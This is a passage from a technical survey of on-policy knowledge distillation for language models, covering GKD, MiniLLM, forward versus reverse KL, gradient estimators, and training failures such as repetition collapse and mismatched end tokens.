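The baselines started from the same fine-tuned checkpoints, so the experiments measure what a second stage of training adds to SFT. They don't show that a developer could skip SFT.

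### ImitKD and the step to purely student-written text

In 2020, ImitKD had already treated distillation as imitation learning and trained students on a mixture of their own text and fixed text. In the reported results, these students scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher on translation and summarisation than students trained from scratch. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the student-written text, because the students trained from scratch had no teacher.

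In GKD's terms, ImitKD uses forward KL and, in its simplest form, $\lambda = 0.5$. Agarwal and colleagues added the purely on-policy setting, other divergences and a way to include a reward, and they used students about 26 times larger than ImitKD's. They also compared GKD with f-distill, a 2023 method, which they ran with the same even mixture but with total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. When they distilled into an 800-million-parameter student for summarisation, on-policy GKD with $\beta = 0.9$ beat both ImitKD and f-distill. Both the divergence and the source of the text differed, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

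### What the students gained

The experiments used T5, a family of openly available language models. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. The table gives the scores of the teacher and the two smaller students after SFT and before distillation. ROUGE-2 measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

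| Task | Score | 77M student | 250M student | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles (XSum) | ROUGE-2 | 13.4 | 17.9 | 22 |
| English to German (WMT14) | BLEU | 25.58 | 26.98 | 28 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | % correct | 4.6 | 10.2 or 20.5 | 27.9 |

Agarwal and colleagues give two different starting accuracies on GSM8K for the 250-million-parameter student. The lower one is probably right, because the higher one, 20.5%, would be surprisingly close to the accuracy of a teacher 12 times the student's size.

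Averaged across student sizes, on-policy GKD's improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times that of the baseline distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. These ratios compare improvements, so a ratio near 2 doesn't mean the student became twice as good. In translation, the 250-million-parameter student began only 1.02 BLEU points behind its teacher, so a gain 1.7 times the baseline's could still be well under one point. The summarisation and arithmetic runs behind these ratios used forward KL, as word-level distillation on fixed text does, so they differed from that baseline only in the training text.

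The smallest summarisation student also outscored PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The student had the advantage of training on the task, whereas PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt.

Agarwal and colleagues tested data efficiency by training the 77-million-parameter student with on-policy GKD on 10,000 articles, 5% of the summarisation set, without human summaries. It did better than students trained by ImitKD or word-level distillation on the whole set with human summaries. One article can yield many training examples if the student writes a new summary each time it comes up. But only the distillation stage used less data, because teacher and student had both been trained on the full dataset during SFT. The comparison used temperature 1, where forward KL did poorly. Both baselines use forward KL, so the choice of divergence may explain part of the difference.

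Agarwal and colleagues also tested distillation for general use, on a collection of 5.36 million instructions and answers covering 62 tasks. The test questions came from two benchmarks outside that collection, MMLU, which consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, which consists of 23 tasks on which PaLM had scored below the average human rater. On-policy GKD with reverse KL did best, with reported improvements of 2 points on BBH and 1 on MMLU. These are small compared with the initial gaps between student and teacher, about 10 points on BBH and 17 on MMLU. The student was probably the 250-million-parameter model, which they name in both the set-up and the evaluation, although the caption to the results lists the 800-million one. They left out sequence-level distillation because generating that much text with the teacher would have taken too much computation. Generating text with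 the student takes less because the student is smaller.

### What the sweep of λ isolates

The experiment that bears most directly on distribution shift varied $\lambda$, the share of training text written by the student, on GSM8K. From 25% upward, accuracy generally rose with this share and was highest at 100%. The rest of the text came from a fixed set of about 5,300 worked solutions generated by PaLM.

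Accuracy depends on $\lambda$ even when the teacher, the loss and the starting student are fixed, so the teacher's probabilities must be more useful for some texts than for others.

But a smaller mismatch between training and use is only one possible reason for this. Another is that the student's own solutions gave it new text to learn from. By the listed settings, training ran for 40,000 batches of 32 outputs, or 1.28 million outputs. At $\lambda = 0$ the student therefore went through the same 5,300 PaLM solutions about 240 times, while at $\lambda = 1$ it generated new ones for every batch. Agarwal and colleagues had also already fine-tuned both teacher and student on the PaLM solutions. The teacher probably gave most of their tokens a probability close to 1, and a teacher temperature of 0.1 would have pushed those probabilities even closer to 1. The teacher's probabilities on this text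 can have taught the student little that it hadn't already learned in SFT. They would have taught it more on new solutions, even ones written by a third model.

The summarisation experiments partly check this. With about 200,000 articles, the same number of outputs amounts to only six or seven passes through the data. Training on student text still beat training on fixed text, so heavy repetition can't be the whole explanation. The sweep could also understate the benefit of repairing the mismatch if the teacher's predictions are poor after the student makes mistakes. A cleaner test would use fresh text from a different model at every step, and later experiments come closer to that.

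Agarwal and colleagues also tried self-distillation on GSM8K, and the student surpassed its teacher. The two models were the same size, so a larger model's greater capacity can't explain the gain. Repairing the mismatch might explain it, but so might the extra training or learning from probabilities instead of single correct tokens.

### Adding a reward

A student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies its faults. Even large models write summaries with claims that the article doesn't support, so distillation alone may not make a student more faithful. Because GKD already samples outputs from the student, Agarwal and colleagues could score the same outputs with a reward $r$ and maximise

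$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

The objective is pure distillation at $\alpha = 1$ and pure reinforcement learning at $\alpha = 0$. The reward term needs the gradient through sampling, which the distillation term still leaves out.

Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a language model for moving away from its starting point. In their conference slides, Agarwal and colleagues describe their version as replacing that starting point with the teacher. The penalty then also pulls the student towards a better model, rather than only limiting how far it changes.

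In the experiment, the reward was a classifier's estimate of how well the article supports the summary. The student had 250 million parameters, and the divergence was JSD with $\beta = 0.9$. As $\alpha$ rose, the summaries overlapped more with the human ones but gained less in factual consistency. The combined method produced more factually consistent summaries than the teacher, which was 12 times the student's size. It also scored higher on ROUGE-2 than the same reinforcement learning did when it kept the student close to its own starting point.

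The student learned from the reward information that the teacher lacked, and learned from the teacher what a good summary looks like, which the reward did not measure. The size of the consistency gain is less certain because the student was trained on the same classifier score used to measure it, so part of the gain may come from phrasing that the classifier happens to score highly.

### Which parts survive

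By 2026, the basic procedure was widely used, but with narrower settings. *A Brief Overview* credits GKD with formalizing on-policy distillation and describes a frozen teacher that scores the student's text, typically with reverse KL. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) defines the method with student-written text and reverse KL only. In GKD's terms, $\lambda$ is now set to 1, and the definition largely omits the divergences between forward and reverse KL.

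The student still starts from SFT, but the teacher has changed. According to *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, when both come from the same base model, the student is typically an SFT checkpoint and the teacher is that checkpoint after reinforcement learning. This teacher is no larger than the student, so distillation passes on what the teacher learned from reinforcement learning instead of compressing a bigger model. The reward now often reaches the student through the teacher, not through a second term in the student's objective. The paper also describes using several teachers as a standard way to combine skills, with each of the student's outputs going to the teacher for that prompt's subject.

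Hugging Face's *Generalized Knowledge Distillation Trainer*, part of its open training library TRL, lets users set both $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which default to 0.5. With these defaults, the student trains on fixed text about half the time, although according to the documentation, more student-written text works better. Version 1.7.0 of the library lists the trainer as "experimental".

The loss compares the teacher's and student's probabilities token by token, so both models must use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Many model families don't share one. Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* presents an extension, based on Universal Logit Distillation, that lets a developer pair a teacher and a student from different families.

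## What does reverse KL change?

Agarwal and colleagues treated the divergence as a setting to choose for each task, but most later descriptions of on-policy distillation use reverse KL. The choice matters most when the student can't match its teacher everywhere, because the divergence then determines which mismatches remain. Reverse KL also turns distillation into a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher's probabilities provide a reward for every token.

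### Two averages of the same disagreement

At a given prefix, let $q(a)$ be the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi(a)$ the student's. Both divergences use the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities. Forward KL averages it over the teacher's choices, and reverse KL over the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}.$$

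Each is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose that only three tokens could come next. The first and third begin two equally good solutions, the second is a mistake, and neither of two students matches the teacher:

| Model | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
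| Narrow student | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The broad student is closer to the teacher in forward KL, because the narrow student gives only 5% probability to a token that the teacher chooses half the time. The narrow student is closer in reverse KL, because the broad student puts a third of its probability on a token that the teacher almost never chooses. The broad student would make that mistake one time in three and the narrow student one time in twenty, but the narrow student would rarely try the second solution.

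Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Forward KL stretches the curve over all the peaks and the valleys between them, while reverse KL places it on a major peak.

A language model can represent any set of next-token probabilities at a single prefix, unlike a bell curve, which can have only one peak. But a student may not be able to match the teacher at every prefix, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. With enough capacity and training, it would reach the teacher's probabilities under either forward or reverse KL.

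SFT on teacher-written text minimizes forward KL, because its loss, averaged over the teacher's outputs, differs from forward KL only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. Huszár's complaint that ordinary training spreads a model's probability too widely is therefore about forward KL.

### How hard each divergence pushes

A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_a$ into probabilities. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, compare how the two divergences act on these logits:

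$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a) - q(a), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\right].$$

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. Suppose a prefix has two possible next tokens, and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5 while the student gives the first only 0.001. The forward KL gradient for the first token's logit is $0.001 - 0.5$, or about $-0.5$, so training raises the logit. For reverse KL, the log-ratio is $-6.21$ and the divergence is 0.69, so the gradient is $0.001 \times (-6.21 - 0.69)$, or about $-0.007$. This is about 70 times smaller because reverse KL multiplies the gradient by the student's probability, $\pi(a)$. Reverse KL therefore gives a student little help in discovering a good method that it almost never uses.

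The push from reverse KL grows as the student's probability for the token rises, so its disadvantage relative to forward KL shrinks during training. With plain gradient descent in small steps on these two logits, the student takes about 14 times as long to reach a probability of 25% under reverse KL as under forward KL.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it only 0.001, forward KL again pushes with a force of 0.5, now downwards, while reverse KL pushes down with a force of 1.7. If the teacher's probability is one in a million, forward KL's force is still 0.5, but reverse KL's rises to about 3.5. Forward KL's force on a single logit never exceeds 1, while reverse KL's has no upper limit.

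This difference affects how much the source of the text should matter. Piskorz and colleagues prove that if two sources lead to similar prefixes, they also produce similar forward KL updates, provided the logits aren't too sensitive to changes in the parameters. Reverse KL has no such guarantee, because a few prefixes with extreme log-ratios can dominate the update. They therefore expected reverse KL to benefit more from student-written text, and tested this by trying each combination of KL direction and text source.

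### Distillation as reward maximisation

The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the output is the sum of the token log-ratios. The reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole outputs is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

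Minimising this is the same as maximising the expected sum of

$$r_t = \log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The student generates an output, and each token receives a reward, which is positive if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. In the three-token example, the broad student receives 0.39 for either good token and $-2.81$ for the mistake. Its average reward is $-0.68$, the negative of its reverse KL. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the average reward equals the negative reverse KL at every prefix, so it can never exceed zero.

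This reward measures agreement with the teacher, not whether the final answer is correct, so a wrong answer that the teacher would also give can score well. The reward also changes during training because it includes a term for the student's own probabilities. This term keeps the outputs varied. Without it, the reward would be only $\log q$, and the best policy would be to write the teacher's most probable output every time.

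Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, connect this reward to ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning, which often subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\rho$, such as the student's starting checkpoint. They add and subtract $\log\rho$ in the distillation objective, which then becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\rho).$$

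The first term rewards outputs to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the reference does, and the second is the usual penalty with a weight of 1. The two occurrences of $\rho$ cancel, so any reference model gives the same objective. But the reward is easy to interpret if the reference is the model from which the teacher was trained by reinforcement learning. If that training reached its optimum, $\log(q/\rho)$ is the original reward up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The student then receives this reward as a separate number for each token rather than a single score for the whole output.

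Yang and colleagues also multiplied the reward term by a factor $c$, which makes the ideal student proportional to $q^{c}\rho^{1-c}$. Suppose the reference model gives a correct output a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, with only one alternative output. With $c = 2$, the ideal student gives the correct output 64%, which is higher than the teacher does. They report that factors above 1 improved on standard distillation in maths and programming, for several combinations of teacher and student size. The method assumes that moving further from the reference in the teacher's direction keeps helping, which is plausible for a teacher just trained with reinforcement learning but needn't hold in general.

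### MiniLLM, the early full version

Gu and colleagues were early to apply this objective to large language models, in June 2023. They extended Huszár's argument against forward KL to small students trained from large teachers. They argued that reverse KL would let a student write text to which the teacher assigns high probability, within the limits of the student's capacity.

Their method, MiniLLM, uses a policy gradient, the standard way in reinforcement learning to improve average reward over sampled actions:

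$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right], \qquad R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} r_s.$$

$R_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ to the end. (The published formula has $R_t - 1$, but the $-1$ has no effect on the gradient on average.) Training raises or lowers each token's probability according to $R_t$, so the student also learns to avoid tokens that lead to text it handles badly.

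Among other problems, training with this gradient alone produced noisy updates, because each token's weight depends on everything sampled after it. Gu and colleagues reduced the noise by separating $r_t$ from the later rewards and computing the gradient of its average exactly, over the whole vocabulary.

The student also learned to write very short or even empty answers. Since the average reward at any prefix is zero or below, each further token tends to lower the total reward, and stopping early avoids this. The remedy was to average the later rewards instead of summing them.

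Small students also produced degenerate text that scored well, such as repeated phrases, probably because a teacher usually gives high probability to repeating a phrase that has already appeared several times. In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues therefore drew each token of the training text from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. Fully correcting for this mixture requires multiplying probability ratios over all tokens so far, which adds a lot of noise, so they used only the current token's ratio and accepted some bias.

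Gu and colleagues used about 12,500 instructions with human-written answers. Their teachers had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and their students 120 million to 7 billion, and both first underwent SFT on these data. In the LLaMA family, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 76.4 on the held-out instructions after reverse-KL distillation, compared with 73.7 after word-level distillation, 73.6 after sequence-level distillation and 73.0 after SFT alone. Its teacher scored 79.0. GPT-4 was the judge, and a score of 100 would mean that it rated the model's answers as highly as the human ones. On another instruction set, the reverse-KL student's word overlap with the reference answers (Rouge-L) was 40.2, above the teacher's 38.5.

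The smallest GPT-2 student's performance depended on the tricks. Its Rouge-L was 24.6 with the full method, 23.7 without the exact single-step term, 20.4 without mixing the teacher into the sampling, and 14.7 without length normalisation. SFT alone gave 23.3, so removing either of the last two tricks made reverse KL on the student's own text worse than SFT. The reverse KL still fell in those runs while the student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless text, so a falling divergence is not enough to show that distillation is working.

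Gu and colleagues also measured how errors accumulate, using a measure that Arora and colleagues proposed in 2022. For the baselines, the excess error kept growing along the output. For MiniLLM, it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens. MiniLLM's advantage over the baselines was also greater when the reference answer had six or more tokens than when it was shorter. Gu and colleagues attribute this to longer answers having more modes. The same pattern would appear if the benefit came from training on the student's own prefixes, since errors can build up more in a long answer.

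Gu and colleagues found little loss of diversity. In the LLaMA student's answers, 99.0% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 99.5% after SFT. This measure doesn't show whether repeated answers to the same prompt would differ, which is where a mode-seeking student should lose diversity. They set that question aside, arguing that one correct answer is enough for many applications.

### What the usual update leaves out

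Most later versions replace $R_t$ with $r_t$, so the update for each token uses only that token's reward. Yang and colleagues describe this as a discount factor of 0, which means ignoring all later rewards. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls it standard practice to treat the sampled text as fixed when computing the loss, which has the same effect.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, split the full gradient into a part for the current token and a part for later ones. In the form that *GR-OPD* (2026) gives, with $D_t$ for the reverse KL at the prefix before token $t$,

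$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta D_t\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s>t} D_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

Like GKD, the usual update keeps only the first sum.

Suppose again that a teacher uses two methods equally often and a student can carry out only one of them. The first token decides the method, and the student also chooses evenly. The student matches the teacher exactly after choosing the method it knows, but choosing the other adds a later divergence of 2 that no training can remove. The usual update leaves the choice at 50–50 because the two models agree at the first token. The full gradient includes the later divergence, and the total is lowest when the student chooses the method it can't carry out with probability $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2})$, about 12%.

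Gu and colleagues argued for reverse KL on the grounds that it lets a student keep to what it can do. That argument applies only partly to the method most people now use. The usual update can still make the student favour one token over another at a given prefix, but it doesn't steer the student away from tokens that lead to problems later in the sequence.

Tang and Munos tested the difference by distilling a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into one with 8 billion, using 7,500 maths prompts and four sampled outputs per gradient estimate. The full gradient reduced the sequence-level divergence faster than the best token-level version, and noise-reduction techniques made it faster still. Tang and Munos measured only the divergence, which can fall while the text gets worse, as the MiniLLM runs without length normalisation show. Their experiment therefore does not show whether the full gradient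 also gives more correct answers.

With several teachers, the missing term matters even if the student has unlimited capacity. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the best student for sequence-level reverse KL weights each token by all the continuations that could follow it. A token gets less weight when the teachers disagree about what comes after it. Matching the teachers' combined preferences one token at a time omits these weights, so it generally produces a different student.

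### One token, a few tokens or the whole vocabulary

The reverse KL at a prefix is a sum over the whole vocabulary. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe three ways to handle this sum:

| Version | Tokens compared at each prefix | Bias at that prefix | Noise from token sampling | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | all | none | none | highest |
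| Top-$k$ | the $k$ most probable | yes | none | moderate |
| Sampled token | the one the student wrote | none | high | lowest |

All three still vary with the outputs the student samples. The bias column refers to the divergence at a fixed prefix. Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that the usual sampled-token update is unbiased at a fixed prefix but biased for the sequence-level objective, because it ignores later rewards.

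With the full vocabulary, memory use grows with the product of the number of outputs, their length and the vocabulary size. For 32 outputs of 4,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, each model produces about 19 billion probabilities. Using only the top 16 tokens at each position requires about 2 million, and using only the sampled token requires 128,000.

The sampled-token version takes little compute because the teacher only has to score the text that the student wrote. In the two-token example, where the student gives a good token a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the true push on the token's logit is 0.007. In 999 of 1,000 visits, the student samples the other token and the estimate is 0.0007. In the remaining visit, the estimate is about 6.2. The estimates average to the true value, but their standard deviation is about 0.2, which is 28 times that value. A large batch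 reduces this noise only if it contains many similar prefixes.

*KL for a KL* (2026) reduces the noise by subtracting the negative of the reverse KL at the prefix from the sampled reward. This leaves the average update unchanged because the subtracted value doesn't depend on the sampled token. Tang and Munos call the equivalent choice near-optimal for whole outputs. The subtraction doesn't always reduce noise, and in the two-token example it raises the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.22.

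Top-$k$ versions keep a few tokens, rescale both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over those tokens, and compute the divergence exactly. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), for example, uses $k = 16$. Li and colleagues choose the student's most probable tokens, which can leave out the tokens the student needs to learn. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the student gives them 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The full reverse KL is 0.51, but over the student's top two tokens it is only 0.006, because the third token is left out. Using the teacher's top two tokens instead, as *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does with a larger set, gives 0.52.

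This example exaggerates the usual bias, because the tokens omitted at a larger $k$ tend to have little probability. In the successful runs that Li and colleagues studied, the tokens on both models' top-$k$ lists held 97–99% of the probability. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) describes top-$k$ as a practical middle ground, which seems fair as long as the chosen tokens include those whose probability the teacher would raise.

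The sampled-token version also allows an easily missed programming error, which is to differentiate the KL estimate directly. The log-ratio $\log(\pi/q)$ of a sampled token is an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, but Tang and Munos show that its gradient is zero on average, so training on it adds only noise. A popular lower-noise estimate, $\log(\pi/q) + q/\pi - 1$, is also unbiased, but its average gradient is that of forward KL, so a developer who differentiates it trains on the wrong divergence without intending to.

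A correct implementation treats the log-ratio as a fixed reward and multiplies it by the gradient of the token's log-probability. Differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the same gradient, even though that quantity is a biased estimate of the divergence. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains with this version.

In Tang and Munos's distillation from 70 to 8 billion parameters, the correct token-level loss steadily reduced the reverse KL, while the lower-noise estimate made little progress. This result is weak evidence about forward KL computed over the full vocabulary. The sampled version of forward KL weights each token by $q/\pi$, which in the two-token example is 500 for a token that the student generates once in 1,000 visits.

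### Direction and text source are separate choices

Reverse KL is usually paired with student-written text, and forward KL with teacher-written text. Piskorz and colleagues give two mathematical reasons. First, token-level reverse KLs, averaged over the student's outputs, add up to the sequence-level reverse KL, and the same is true of forward KLs on the teacher's outputs. Second, if the loss uses only one token per prefix, a token from the student's text can be used to estimate reverse KL, and one from the teacher's text can be used to estimate forward KL.

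Neither reason prevents other combinations. At the student-written prefix "5 + 2 = 7, and", the forward KL was 1.15 and the reverse KL was 1.36. A developer can train on either one, there or at a prefix from a textbook. Even when training uses only one token per prefix, a developer can draw that token from the teacher at the student's prefix and use it in the loss without adding it to the text.

| | Text from the teacher or a dataset | Text from the student |
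|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | word-level and sequence-level distillation | GKD's summarisation and arithmetic runs |
| Reverse KL | possible but unusual | MiniLLM (mostly student text) and most current on-policy distillation |

Zhang likewise separates how the prefixes are produced from how the feedback is used. MiniLLM differs from its baselines in both respects, since they use forward KL on fixed text. Its lead of about three points over word-level distillation in the LLaMA family could therefore come from reverse KL, from the student's own prefixes, or from both. GKD's sweep over the share of student text avoids this confusion by keeping the divergence fixed, but it does not show whether results under reverse KL would have changed in the same way.

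## When does a teacher's feedback on the student's own text fail?

On-policy distillation relies on a teacher to predict what should follow text that the teacher would not have written. This was fairly easy in the GKD experiments, where outputs were short and the students had already been through SFT on the same data as their teachers. By 2026, developers were distilling reasoning thousands of tokens long, often between models with quite different training, and several research groups reported cases in which students of strong teachers did not improve or got much worse. The failure can come from the student's text, the teacher's predictions on it, or the estimator that turns those predictions into an update.

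### Stronger teachers with nothing to teach

Li and colleagues distilled R1-Distill-1.5B, one of the small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's text, from each of two teachers and tested it on competition maths. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other, R1-Distill-7B, had more than four times as many parameters and slightly higher test scores. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL-1.5B but didn't improve at all when R1-Distill-7B was the teacher.

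Li and colleagues then reversed the direction, making JustRL-1.5B the student and its own earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, the teacher. The student lost nearly all its gains from reinforcement learning. When R1-Distill-7B was the teacher instead, JustRL-1.5B fell to about the same level along almost the same curve, even though this teacher scored higher than the student at the start. They infer that the two teachers give nearly the same next-token probabilities on the student's prefixes, and that these probabilities reflect patterns the teachers share but barely reflect the larger model's better maths.

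They conclude that a teacher must reason in a similar way to the student and have something new to teach it. Two more comparisons support the need for new knowledge. R1-Distill-1.5B learned much more from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is R1-Distill-7B after reinforcement learning, than from R1-Distill-7B itself. A matching pair of teachers from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, gave the same result. To test the need for similar reasoning, they taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly comparable scores. The student learned more from a base model trained with reinforcement learning than from the standard Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode. At the start, the student's 16 most probable next tokens also overlapped more with the first teacher's. The overlap with Qwen3-4B later caught up, but the student trained by Qwen3-4B remained less accurate.

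A developer can measure this overlap before training. It is harder to tell in advance whether a teacher has something new to offer, because Li and colleagues infer this from how the teacher was trained. One could explain almost any failed run afterwards by saying the teacher had nothing new to teach.

The choice of teacher caused the failure in these comparisons, but the feedback from the failing teacher, R1-Distill-7B, was still informative. When one correct and one incorrect student output were paired at random, R1-Distill-7B gave the correct one the higher average reward 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suggest that the changes R1-Distill-7B's feedback makes to the student at different tokens partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

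Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, measured this kind of interference. When they updated a student on a single position, the probability of the sampled token almost always moved in the direction of its reward. In ordinary training, it did so only about half the time, because all positions share the same parameters. They found this interference in several teacher–student pairs, so it probably doesn't explain on its own why one run fails and another succeeds.

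### Late in a long answer

Even the pairing that worked, JustRL-1.5B teaching R1-Distill-1.5B, had problems with long outputs. Of the six limits on output length that Li and colleagues tried, 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results. With 500 or 1,000 tokens, the student had too little text to learn from, and with 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions first became erratic at the ends of its answers, and the problem spread towards the beginning as training continued.

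One experiment took student outputs of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points above after 16,000. By then, the teacher could do little to improve the final answer. This doesn't directly show that its next-token predictions were bad, because outputs of that length probably include many that had already gone wrong, and the result may then be much the same whichever model continues.

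*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* gives examples of such late text. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, an SFT version of the same model. In one output, the student reached a usable answer, kept checking it, began repeating "wait" and eventually produced malformed text. The teacher still gave many of these tokens a high probability. The examples are hand-picked, but the gaps between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities also became more extreme at several later positions.

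Zhang and colleagues found that their teacher rarely repeated itself when it started from the original prompt, but did so more often when it continued a student's text from around the point where the student had begun to loop. Both models contribute to the repetition, because the student writes the first repetitions and the teacher then predicts more of them.

### Repetition that earns a reward

This weakness can ruin a whole training run. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 13,000 maths problems, using R1-Distill-7B or OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. In all three pairings, accuracy rose at first. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly every output began to run to the length limit. The share of outputs with highly repetitive endings jumped from almost zero to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy on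 a standard maths test dropped sharply.

Suppose a student has written the same sentence three times. The student gives the first word of a fourth repeat a probability of 0.90, and the teacher gives it 0.99. The reward for that word is $\log(0.99/0.90) \approx 0.10$, so the update makes the repetition more likely. The next batch contains more loops, which make up more of the update. Luo and colleagues found that repetitive tokens received higher rewards than other tokens throughout training, but had little effect while they were rare. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average reward was four to nine times that of the rest.

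MiniLLM, whose update counts later rewards, produced answers that were too short, which is the opposite problem. The usual update leaves out those rewards, so it doesn't penalise a student for writing too much. Length exploitation therefore requires a student that generates loops, a teacher that assigns them high probability, and an estimator that scores each token without counting later rewards.

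Zhang and colleagues traced a similar collapse to a much simpler cause, a mismatch between the tokens that the two models used to end their answers. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, gave almost no probability to the end token used by the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so training suppressed it. The student hardly ever sampled the teacher's end token, so it didn't learn to use that one instead. The student's outputs grew longer and more repetitive, and fewer of them finished within the length limit. The collapse disappeared when the researchers aligned the two tokens or left end tokens out of the update.

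While the student was collapsing, its probabilities still overlapped strongly with the teacher's, because inside a loop both models predict the next repeat. Zhang and colleagues call this "spurious agreement". In Li and colleagues' successful run, the share of tokens on both models' top-16 lists rose from about 72% to 91%, but high overlap can also mean that both models are stuck in the same loop. Mismatched end tokens might also have set off some of the collapses that Luo and colleagues saw.

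### Which tokens the feedback helps

These experiments judge a teacher by the outcome of a training run. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, instead checked individual tokens, without training the student. At a given prefix, they had the student continue many times from each of several possible next tokens, and counted how often it reached a correct answer. Let $P_j$ be the student's success rate after token $j$, $\pi(j)$ its probability of choosing that token, and $\bar P$ its average success rate at that prefix. The push on token $j$'s logit that would most improve the student's success is then

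$$g_j = \pi(j)\,\big(P_j - \bar P\big).$$

The push from reverse KL has the same form, with $\log(q(j)/\pi(j))$ in place of $P_j$, where $q$ is the teacher. Armandpour and colleagues compared the directions of the two pushes on a scale from +1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). They used Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and eight teachers. Three were larger Qwen3 models, and the other five were the student itself with a worked solution in its prompt.

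On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average score was only 0.027 for the smaller student and 0.026 for the larger one, with standard deviations of 0.83 to 0.91. Part of this spread comes from the measure, because when a comparison involves only two tokens whose probabilities add up to 1, the pushes either agree completely or oppose each other completely. In that case, an average of 0.027 would mean that the teacher favoured the better token about 51% of the time.

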